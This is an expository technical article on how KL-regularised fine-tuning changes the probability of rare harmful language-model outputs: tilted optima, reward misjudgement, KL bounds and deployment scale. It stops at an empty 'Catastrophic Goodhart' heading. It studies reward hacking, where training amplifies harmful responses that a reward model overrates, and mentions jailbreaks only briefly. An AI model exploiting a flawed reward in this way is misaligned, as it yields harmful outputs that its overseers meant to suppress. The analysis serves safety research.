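# Tail probabilities of rare harmful outputs under KL-regularised fine-tuning

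## Language models as probability distributions, and why rare outputs matter

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example answers or on judgements about which of two answers is better. A common form of this training raises the probability of answers that people prefer and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty depends on a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the method is called KL-regularised fine-tuning. This training usually makes harmful answers less frequent but seldom eliminates them, and with billions of messages a day, even a very small remaining probability leads to actual harmful answers.

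The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the draw yields an end marker. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

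π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Suppose a model nearly always refuses a question about bomb-making, but its first token is "Sure" with a probability of one in a thousand, and half of the responses that begin this way give real instructions. The probability of a harmful response beginning with "Sure" is then one in two thousand. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but two thousand attempts would produce about one set of instructions on average.

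Because the draw is random, the same prompt can get different answers. The temperature setting controls how much they vary by sharpening or flattening the probability distribution over each next token. At temperature 1 the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the "Sure" in the example never appears. This matters for safety testing because most safety benchmarks try each prompt once per configuration, often at temperature 0, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026). Earlier work that Broadwater reviews found that instruction-tuned models frequently switched between refusal and compliance on the same harmful prompt when only the random seed or the temperature changed.

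### The objective of preference training

Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, often drastically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, trained only to predict web text, gives the name and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops. The base model could also have produced the short answer, but many other plausible continuations shared the probability.

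The reference model, written π_ref, is the model that fine-tuning starts from. Researchers also call it the base model, which can mislead because it has often had some tuning already. In the recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared, according to Lambert, developers first trained the raw network on about 10,000 example answers so that it would follow the question-and-answer format. They then started preference training from this instruction-tuned network.

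Preference training also needs a measure of what people like. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. Its output is a single number r(x, y) for a complete response, the reward. That number is only a proxy for what people want, and a model trained hard enough on it can drift into odd text that scores well and pleases nobody. The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model. Training then looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible, on average over the training prompts:

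expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, and in this objective the average runs over the tuned model's own outputs:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as their distributions become more different. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point and leaves less room to increase reward.

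Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt half the time and complies half the time, and a refusal earns one more point of reward than compliance. Moving to 90% refusals, with nothing else changed, raises the expected reward by 0.4. The KL divergence from the reference model is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.04, much less than the gain. If β is 2, the penalty is 0.74, more than the gain, and training that reached the optimum would produce a smaller shift.

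Two families of methods try to optimise this objective. Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does so explicitly. The model generates responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring responses more probable, with the KL penalty subtracted from the score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. This works because the objective has an exact optimum, the tilted distribution, in which each response's reward determines how far its probability moves from the reference model's. The reward can therefore be rewritten as a log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, and the human choices can train the model directly. Neither method is guaranteed to reach the optimum, because both use finite data and adjust a network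 whose parameters all responses share, so a change meant for one response alters others.

Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, which can include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and merging several specialised models into one. The KL-regularised objective describes one stage of this training. Comparing a published base model with its published chat version shows the combined effect of all the stages, so such comparisons are a limited test of a theory about the KL penalty.

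### What counts as harm, and where rarity comes from

Any single long response is improbable, whether or not it is harmful. If each token has a probability of one half, a given 200-token response has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The probability of a set of responses is more useful. For a given prompt x, the harm event E is the set of responses that a stated judge counts as harmful. The harm probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled response falls in E, which is the sum of π(y|x) over all y in E.

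Which outputs count as harmful depends heavily on the judge. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic judge that scores each response at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counts a response as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would also include responses that score 0.5, so the probability of harm would be the same or higher for the same model. Broadwater counts as a failure every response that the judge does not label safe and coherent, which includes gibberish as well as dangerous instructions. Both studies report probabilities of failure on safety prompts, but they define failure differently, so their rates cannot be compared directly.

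Harm probability also leaves out severity, or how bad the outcome is. A crude insult and a working synthesis route can both count as one event. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and warns that training for good average performance can fail to control the probability of such behaviour. In the objective above, for example, a catastrophic response with a reward of −1,000 and a probability of one in a billion lowers the expected reward by only one millionth of a point, far below the noise in any training run.

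Training may never sample a rare harmful response. Lambert reports that the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned this way, used 31,000 prompts. If the model gave one response to each prompt, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million response at least once would be about 3%. Any effect fine-tuning has on the probability of such a response therefore comes mostly from the rewards given to more common responses.

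A harmful output can be rare because the prompt is unusual or because the model rarely gives that response to an ordinary prompt. The Alignment Research Center studies rare prompts, using a model that returns one action for each input, so only the input is random. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and study randomness in the response. In their tests, several safety-tuned models gave harmful answers to some prompts only after thousands of samples. In deployment, both the prompt and the response vary, and the overall rate of harm is the average of p(x), the probability of a harmful response to prompt x, over the prompts that users send.

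Two models can have the same average rate of harmful answers but differ in how that risk is spread across prompts. For example, one model might always answer harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the rest, while another answers every prompt harmfully with a probability of one in a million. Over the same traffic, both have a harm rate of 10⁻⁶. A filter that recognised the dangerous prompts would make the first model safe but would not help the second. A tester or user who resends an ordinary prompt enough times would eventually get a harmful answer from the second model, but would get one from the first only by finding a dangerous prompt. Real systems lie somewhere in between, with harm probabilities that differ from prompt to prompt by many orders of magnitude.

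### The arithmetic of scale

The more often people use a model, the smaller the probabilities that matter. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them still sends about 26 messages a week, the total is about 4.4 billion messages a day. This rough estimate may be low, because people tend to write more as they get used to the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

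The expected number of harmful outputs is the number of queries times the average probability of harm per query. If that probability is one in a billion, 4.4 billion messages a day would produce between four and five harmful outputs daily on average. This holds even if the queries are not independent.

The chance of at least one harmful output differs from the expected number of harmful outputs. For n independent queries, each with harm probability p, the expected number is np and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. The two are easily confused because they are almost equal when np is small. For example, when np is 0.01, the chance is also about 1%. Angell and colleagues equate the two in a footnote about a million daily queries with a harm probability of one in a million. The expected number there is one per day, but the chance of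 at least one on a given day is about 63%, because about 37% of days have none and some have two or three. The chance reaches 95% when the expected number is three.

If each response has probability p of being harmful, the chance that a judge finds no harm in N independent responses is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. A tester who sees no harm can therefore rule out harm probabilities above about 3/N with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Ten thousand clean responses are consistent with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which at 4.4 billion messages a day would be about 1.3 million harmful outputs daily. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean responses. Some benchmarks draw only three responses per prompt. The 3/N approximation is poor for so small a sample, but the exact formula shows that three clean responses rule out only harm probabilities above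 63% for that prompt.

The bound applies only to what the tester sampled. Ten thousand responses to one prompt bound the harm probability for that prompt alone. One response to each of ten thousand prompts bounds the average harm probability across prompts, provided that the tester drew them from the same traffic the model will receive. That average can be low even if a few prompts have very high risk. The bound also assumes that responses are independent. Broadwater adopts this assumption for convenience but warns that shared model state or serving-side effects can correlate repeated responses, which would make the stated confidence too high.

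Evaluations before release usually sample far too few responses to measure very rare harms. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts tests on thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day. It gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of trials and succeeds after a million. Counting harmful responses directly is impractical at that scale, so any estimate of a very rare harm has to use other evidence. The reference model is an obvious source, because a response that fine-tuning has made too rare to count may still be common enough there to measure. Using that measurement requires knowing how the probability of harm on a prompt under the reference model relates to the probability after fine-tuning.

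## How the KL-regularised optimum changes the odds of a harmful output

The exact solution to the KL-regularised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of harm after ideal training is the sum of the new probabilities of the harmful responses. It therefore depends on how often the reference model produces harm and how the reward scores harmful and harmless responses.

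### The tilted distribution

For one prompt x, the optimum is the distribution π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ_y π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

A reward r equals β · ln exp(r/β), so both sums fit under one logarithm:

−β · Σ_y π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator gives each response a weight, but the weights do not usually add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their total. Dividing each weight by Z(x) gives the tilted distribution:

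π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) give versions of this proof. The second paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, but the formulas below use it for the coefficient itself.

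Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because Z(x) absorbs the constant. Doubling both the rewards and β does not change it either, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every response the reference model can produce still has a nonzero probability at the optimum. A response with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, describe the same limit for a method whose target is a tilt of a frozen reference model. Such a method can only preserve or reweight the kinds of output the reference model already produces.

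If the rewards for a prompt span four points, the KL-regularised optimum can reduce a response's probability by a factor of up to 55 at β = 1, and up to about nine million at β = 0.25. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty stops a model from collapsing onto a few outputs, but this is true only in the sense that no probability reaches zero.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that any model with a lower harm probability than the optimum, π*, must do worse on the KL-regularised objective. The way to eliminate harm from π* that lowers the objective least is to delete the harmful responses and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This lowers the objective by −β · ln(1 − p*), where p* is the harm probability under π*. The reduction is tiny when harm is rare. If p* is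 one in a million and β is 1, it is about a millionth of a reward point.

### From single responses to the odds of harm

Let p be the harm probability under the reference model. Let m1 be the average of exp(r/β) over harmful responses, and m0 the same average over harmless ones, with both averages taken under the reference model. The harmful responses then have a total weight of p · m1 and the harmless ones (1 − p) · m0, so the harm probability at the optimum is

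p* = p · m1 / [p · m1 + (1 − p) · m0]

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

p* / (1 − p*) = [p / (1 − p)] · (m1 / m0)

The log-odds of harm therefore shift by ln(m1/m0). This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with m1/m0 in place of the likelihood ratio. When harm is rare before and after training, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so training multiplies the harm probability by about m1/m0.

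Shapira and colleagues write the result as a difference in probabilities, p* − p = p(1 − p)(m1 − m0)/Z. They observe that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost never shows the bad behaviour, and conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. That conclusion understates the risk of severe harms, because a small p(1 − p) makes the absolute change small but does not reduce the ratio m1/m0. If that ratio is 100, a harm probability of one in a billion becomes one in ten million. At 4.4 billion messages a day, this would mean about 440 harmful outputs daily instead of four or five.

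The odds formula also applies to rewards that do not measure harm. Suppose a coding task gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 otherwise. If harmful and harmless programs pass equally often, m1 equals m0 and the odds of harm do not change. If 90% of the harmful programs pass and only 30% of the harmless ones do, the odds rise as β falls, towards a limit of three times their original value.

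Both averages depend on the prompt, so the same training can multiply the odds of harm by different amounts on different prompts. This is one reason to doubt that a single sharpening exponent could describe the change.

### The covariance identity and the mean reward gap

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour. Let g(x, y) be a bounded measure of the behaviour, for example 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The average of g under the optimum is the reference average of g · exp(r/β) divided by Z, and Z is itself the reference average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference average of g gives

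E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

Here E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the reference model's responses, those that show the behaviour have a higher average exponential weight than those that don't. In principle, a researcher can predict the direction of the change using only samples from the reference model and their rewards.

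When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large compared with the rewards, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in harm probability is then approximately

p(1 − p) · Δ / β

where Δ is the mean reward gap, the average reward of harmful responses minus the average reward of harmless ones. The log-odds shift by about Δ/β. Average rewards are much easier to estimate than averages of exponentials, and Shapira and colleagues use the mean gap in their experiments with public reward models.

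The approximation can fail badly when optimisation is stronger. The reason follows from another of their results, which is that as 1/β increases, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g and the reward under the current tilted distribution. For harm, the log-odds therefore change at a rate equal to the difference in mean reward between harmful and harmless outputs under that distribution. As 1/β increases, the highest-scoring responses within each group gain weight, so this difference can shrink and then change sign.

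Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this happens. For one prompt, every harmful response scores 1, while 90% of harmless responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Harmless responses average only 0.3, so weak optimisation raises the odds of harm, by about 22% at β = 2. Stronger optimisation shifts probability towards the harmless responses that score 3, and at β = 0.5 the odds of harm fall to about 18% of their original value. The change switches from an increase to a decrease near β = 1.07. If the unusually high scores belong to harmful responses instead, weak optimisation can lower the odds of harm and stronger optimisation can raise them.

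### When the reward misjudges a few harmful responses

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 samples, and every harmless response scores 0, so that m0 is 1. In the first case, the reward recognises all harm and gives every harmful response −4. In the second, it overlooks 1% of the harmful probability and scores those responses 0, like harmless ones. In the third, it mistakes the same 1% for excellent answers and scores them +2. The formula gives these harm probabilities at the optimum:

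| KL coefficient β | All harmful responses score −4 | 1% of harm scores 0 | 1% of harm scores +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.25 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Stronger optimisation keeps lowering the probability of a harmful output as long as the reward penalises all harm. If the reward fails to penalise 1% of harm, that probability levels off at about one in a million, which is the reference model's probability of producing the unpenalised responses. Optimisation almost eliminates the other 99%, but the reward provides no incentive to reduce these.

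In the last column, harm becomes rarer and then more common as β falls. Its rate reaches a minimum of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ near β = 1.13, returns to the reference model's rate near β = 0.43, and is 30 times that rate at β = 0.25. The misjudged responses also make up a growing share of all harm, from 1% under the reference model to 80% at β = 1 and nearly all of it at β = 0.25.

The average reward of harmful responses is nearly the same in all three cases: −4, −3.96 and −3.94. In the last case, using only the mean reward gap would give a roughly seven-million-fold reduction in the harm probability at β = 0.25. But the harm probability depends mainly on the small group of harmful responses that the reward scores too highly, because a group's contribution grows in proportion to its share of harmful responses but exponentially with its reward. Even if this group made up 0.01% of harmful responses instead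 of 1%, the harm probability at β = 0.25 would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1 × 10⁻¹¹ if no harmful responses were scored too highly.

Ordinary checks of a reward model can easily miss such a group. In the example with a 1% share, a reviewer would need about a million reference samples to collect 100 harmful responses, and there would still be a 37% chance that none of those 100 was misjudged. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in a model with one good output and many rare bad ones that an automatic judge overrates. Suppose the bad outputs have a combined probability of one in 10,000, and the judge gives them +1 where the true value is −1. The judge's average error on reference samples is only 0.0002 points, but bad outputs make up 69% of all outputs at the optimum for β = 0.1.

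Human labels on samples from the reference model do little to repair the judge. If there are 100 equally likely bad outputs and the repair corrects only those people have labelled, even 700,000 labels would leave about 50 uncorrected on average. A theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that, with 95% probability, at least 12 would remain. They propose instead labelling outputs drawn from a model already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. About 1,500 labels are then enough to correct all 100 with 95% probability. These numbers come from a deliberately simple mathematical model, in which a label on one bad output gives no information about the others.

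Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes more generally when tilting can make harm more common. If the reward equals the true quality of a response, tilting raises the chance of exceeding any quality threshold, so harm defined as quality below a threshold never becomes more common. If the reward also includes a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, the tilt is also multiplied by the average exponential weight of that feature among responses of the same quality. As β shrinks, this factor can outweigh the effect of quality.

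A developer who can detect harm directly could subtract a penalty from the reward of every harmful response. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from raising the harm probability is β · ln(m1/m0), or zero if that is negative. In the last column of the table, where β = 0.25, this is about 0.85 points. A penalty of 3.7 points would reduce the harm probability to one in a billion. Both figures assume that the detector flags all harmful responses. If it misses the same 1% that the reward scores wrongly, the penalty doesn't change the weight of those responses.

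### Small reward differences under strong optimisation

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding result for two individual responses:

ln[π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x)] = ln[π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β

At β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a response that scores 0.1 points higher than an alternative that was equally likely under the reference model becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as that alternative. If two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

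Under very strong optimisation, therefore, nearly all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward, and the harm probability approaches the reference model's probability of harm within that group. In the table's three cases, this limit is zero, about one in a million, and one. In the last case, the model becomes almost always harmful, although at β = 1 training had made it about ten times safer.

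A rare response becomes more likely than a common one when its reward advantage exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio of the common response's reference probability to its own. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two high-reward outputs that score 0.75 and 1, where the better one is about seven times rarer. By this formula, the better output should become the more likely one as β falls below 0.132, and in their simulation this happens between 0.15 and 0.10. In the example above, the misjudged harmful responses have a combined reference probability of one in a million and a reward advantage of two points, so they become as likely as the harmless responses at about β = 0.145.

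### Best-of-N sampling as reweighting

Developers can also use a reward without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, the software draws N responses from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this too reweights the reference distribution. If no two responses tie, the probability of returning y is

N · π_ref(y|x) · U(y)^(N−1)

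where U(y) is the chance that a fresh reference sample scores no higher than y. The change in the average of a behaviour g is N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)), so selection amplifies behaviours that are common among the highest-ranked responses. Unlike the tilted distribution, which training only approximates, this formula describes the procedure exactly.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of rewards, so a harmful response that scores +200 gains no more probability than one that scores +2. Since U(y) is at most 1, no response can become more than N times as probable. In the example with misjudged responses at +2, drawing two samples instead of one reduces the harm probability from 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, because the software returns a recognised harmful response only if both draws are harmful. As N increases further, the harm probability grows roughly in proportion to N and returns to 10⁻⁴ at about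 N = 100. Misjudged responses still account for most of the remaining harm, but their probability grows much more slowly than under an exponential tilt.

### Assumptions behind the formula

The odds formula describes the exact optimum of a fixed objective, for a model that can set the probability of each response to each prompt independently. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training meets neither condition, and that reward models have limited capacity and learn from finite data. Some developers also retrain the reward model between rounds of optimisation, which changes the rewards in the formula and may correct some that were wrong.

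The optimum also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with KL(π_ref ‖ π) in place of KL(π ‖ π_ref), the optimum multiplies each reference probability by β/(Λ − r) instead of an exponential factor, where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This penalty averages over the reference model's outputs, so it stays small when a rare output becomes common. If 1% of harmful responses have a reward of +2 and β = 0.25, the harm probability at the optimum would be about 88%, compared with 0.3% under KL(π ‖ π_ref). They note that some methods, including the popular reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, may have estimated KL(π_ref ‖ π) by accident.

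Because real networks share parameters, training that suppresses common harmful responses may also suppress misjudged ones that resemble them, and the formula would then overestimate the odds of a harmful output. Training could also spread harmful behaviour from one prompt to another. The objective does not constrain the model's behaviour on prompts outside the training set, so its behaviour there depends on how the network generalises.

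Practical algorithms also fail to reach the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method for this stage, as one approximate optimiser that works from sampled responses. Those samples may never include a misjudged response with a probability of one in a million. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to answer "1" or "2" with equal reward for both. The exact optimum would keep the reference model's ratio between the two answers. With the ordinary objective, however, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually "1", which was likelier under the reference model, but sometimes "2".

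A nearly optimal value of the objective also does not show that the harm probability is close to p*. The shortfall from the optimum is β · KL(π ‖ π*), an average over the model's outputs in which rare responses have little weight. In the first column of the table, at β = 1, a model could match the optimum in every other respect and leave the harm probability at 10⁻⁴, about 55 times too high, yet its objective would be only 0.0003 points below the maximum. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) raises the related concern that tilting can move a disproportionate amount of probability to responses with extreme rewards without a proportionate increase in the KL divergence, because the divergence is an average.

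## What a KL limit guarantees about rare outputs

The odds formula describes the exact optimum, which real training rarely reaches. A KL limit gives a guarantee for any tuned model, whatever the reward and training algorithm. If the total KL divergence on a prompt is at most K nats, the harm probability has an upper bound that depends only on K and the reference model's harm probability. For rare harms and realistic values of K, this bound is far too high to be reassuring.

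### Merging responses into two outcomes

Let p be the harm probability under the reference model and q the harm probability under the tuned model. If an observer records only whether each response is harmful, each model reduces to a biased coin. The KL divergence between the two coins is

d(q ‖ p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This can never exceed the KL divergence between the full models. The tuned model's probability for a harmful response y is q times the probability of y given that the response is harmful, and the reference model's probability factors in the same way with p. The log-ratio for y is therefore ln(q/p) plus a log-ratio of conditional probabilities. Harmless responses split in the same way, and averaging over the tuned model's outputs gives

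KL(π ‖ π_ref) = d(q ‖ p) + q · KL(within harmful) + (1 − q) · KL(within harmless)

The last two divergences compare the models inside each group. Neither can be negative, so d(q ‖ p) is at most the total KL. It equals the total when the tuned model rescales each group's probability without changing the proportions inside the group, so the total KL alone gives no tighter bound.

If harm is rare and its probability changes from p to q = kp, the required KL divergence d(q ‖ p) is approximately p · (k ln k − k + 1). Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a thousand requires only 0.006 nats. At 4.4 billion messages a day, that change would raise the number of harmful outputs from 4,400 to 4.4 million a day. Eliminating an event with probability one in a thousand requires about 0.001 nats.

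Real training moves models much further than this. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes using DPO to train GPT-2, a small model already tuned on film reviews, to write positive ones. The KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over 512 prompts, was 6.76 nats, more than a thousand times the divergence needed for the thousandfold increase in harm.

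A limit of 6.76 nats on a prompt would let a harm probability of one in a million rise to 54%. Starting from one in a billion, it could still reach 36%. The ceiling falls so slowly because p enters it only through a logarithm:

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Suppose the reference model produces a harmful output with probability one in ten billion. To guarantee that the fine-tuned model's probability stays below one in a billion, a developer would have to hold the KL divergence to about 1.4 billionths of a nat, which is too small to allow useful training.

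### Why the average barely registers a rare output

Each response contributes its probability under the tuned model times its log-ratio to the KL divergence. In the example above, the harmful responses have a log-ratio of 6.9 but a probability of only 0.001, so they add 0.0069 nats. The harmless responses, which tuning makes slightly less likely, subtract 0.001. Even an extremely large ratio adds little to the divergence if the harmful responses remain rare, because the logarithm grows slowly.

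In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat, or a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁸². They calculate that a model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama 2-chat. The same formula gives only 0.0013 nats for a model that produced it once in a million responses. A KL limit can therefore stop a very improbable output from becoming common, but it does little to stop it from appearing in rare cases.

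Measurement noise would also hide such a change. Amini and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 512 prompts, and their standard KL estimate still had a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, about eight times the KL divergence that the thousandfold increase requires.

### Tokens, prompts and the reference model

Developers often report KL per token, which makes the change from the starting model look small. The bound depends on the total KL over a response, which is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned five safety-trained models on school maths problems and found that most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token of their starting point. Over a 200-token response, that rate would total 60 nats. Making an event of probability p certain requires ln(1/p) nats, so 60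 nats is enough, in principle, to make a response certain even if the starting model gave it once in 10²⁶ samples.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested hard limits on total KL. They tuned the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, the reference model also predicted silence, so continuing added almost no KL. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of it on the same change but only partly succeeded. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the limit, silence was at least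 as frequent, although the KL per token had fallen.

Averaging over prompts weakens the limit further. Sabbaghi and colleagues average their limit over prompts so that a model can change a lot on some of them. If the average limit is 0.01 nats, the divergence can reach 10 nats on a prompt that makes up one thousandth of the traffic, as long as the model doesn't change on other prompts. The harm probability on that prompt could then rise from one in a million to 76%. The two-outcome bound still applies to the average harm probability across prompts, but it only weakly limits the harm probability on the worst prompt.

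A KL limit also only restricts how far the tuned model moves from the reference model, which imperfectly imitates the people whose text it learned from. With a limit of ten nats, tuning could make an event certain even if the reference model produces it in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly said nothing in even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training data, so the tuned teacher was probably much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's.

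Their main theorem gives a reason to expect this. It concerns an idealised learner that weighs every computable explanation of its data. For each explanation, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. Both fit the past data equally well, so the learner must give the switch some probability, and the KL divergence needed to exploit it is at most roughly the length of the extra program. This divergence grows extremely slowly with more training data. Real language models are not such learners, and the Mixtral runs support only part of the argument, that a simple behaviour can be reached with little KL divergence even if people would hardly ever show it.

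Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. If one of those explanations is correct, a KL limit relative to this model implies the same limit relative to the people it imitates. The probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system requests human help. No one yet knows how to build a practical version.

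### A stronger bound when rewards have a limited range

Developers usually set the KL coefficient β and let the divergence settle where it will. For the exact optimum, this gives a better guarantee than a KL limit, provided that all rewards for a prompt lie within a range of width R. The tilted distribution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Since Z is an average of exp(r/β), it lies between the smallest and largest values of that quantity, and the multiplier lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). Adding up the harmful responses gives

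exp(−R/β) · p ≤ p* ≤ exp(R/β) · p

If R/β is 10, the harm probability can rise or fall by a factor of at most about 22,000. A harm probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 2.2%, and one in a billion to at most about one in 45,000. Training cannot reduce a harm probability of one in a thousand below about one in 22 million.

The KL divergence of this optimum is at most R/β, or 10 nats. That limit alone would allow the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to rise to 76%. The reward range gives a much tighter upper bound, proportional to p, because it limits the ratio of fine-tuned to original probability for every response, including the rare ones.

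The factor is a worst case, which the optimum approaches only if nearly all harmful responses get the highest reward and nearly all harmless ones the lowest. In the earlier example with rewards from −4 to +2, the bound at β = 1 allows a 400-fold increase, but harm became about ten times rarer. The bound is uninformative when β is small. At β = 0.001, a reward that ranges from 0 to 1 allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. To guarantee that no harm more than doubles in probability, a developer would need R below 0.69β, which would also prevent any good response from more than doubling in probability.

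Some training uses no KL penalty, so this guarantee does not apply to it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not fix the reward.

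Clipping the reward is a simple way to keep it within a range, but it can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its profits were clipped, all losses beyond the limit would count the same, so the agent would have no incentive to prefer a smaller one.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

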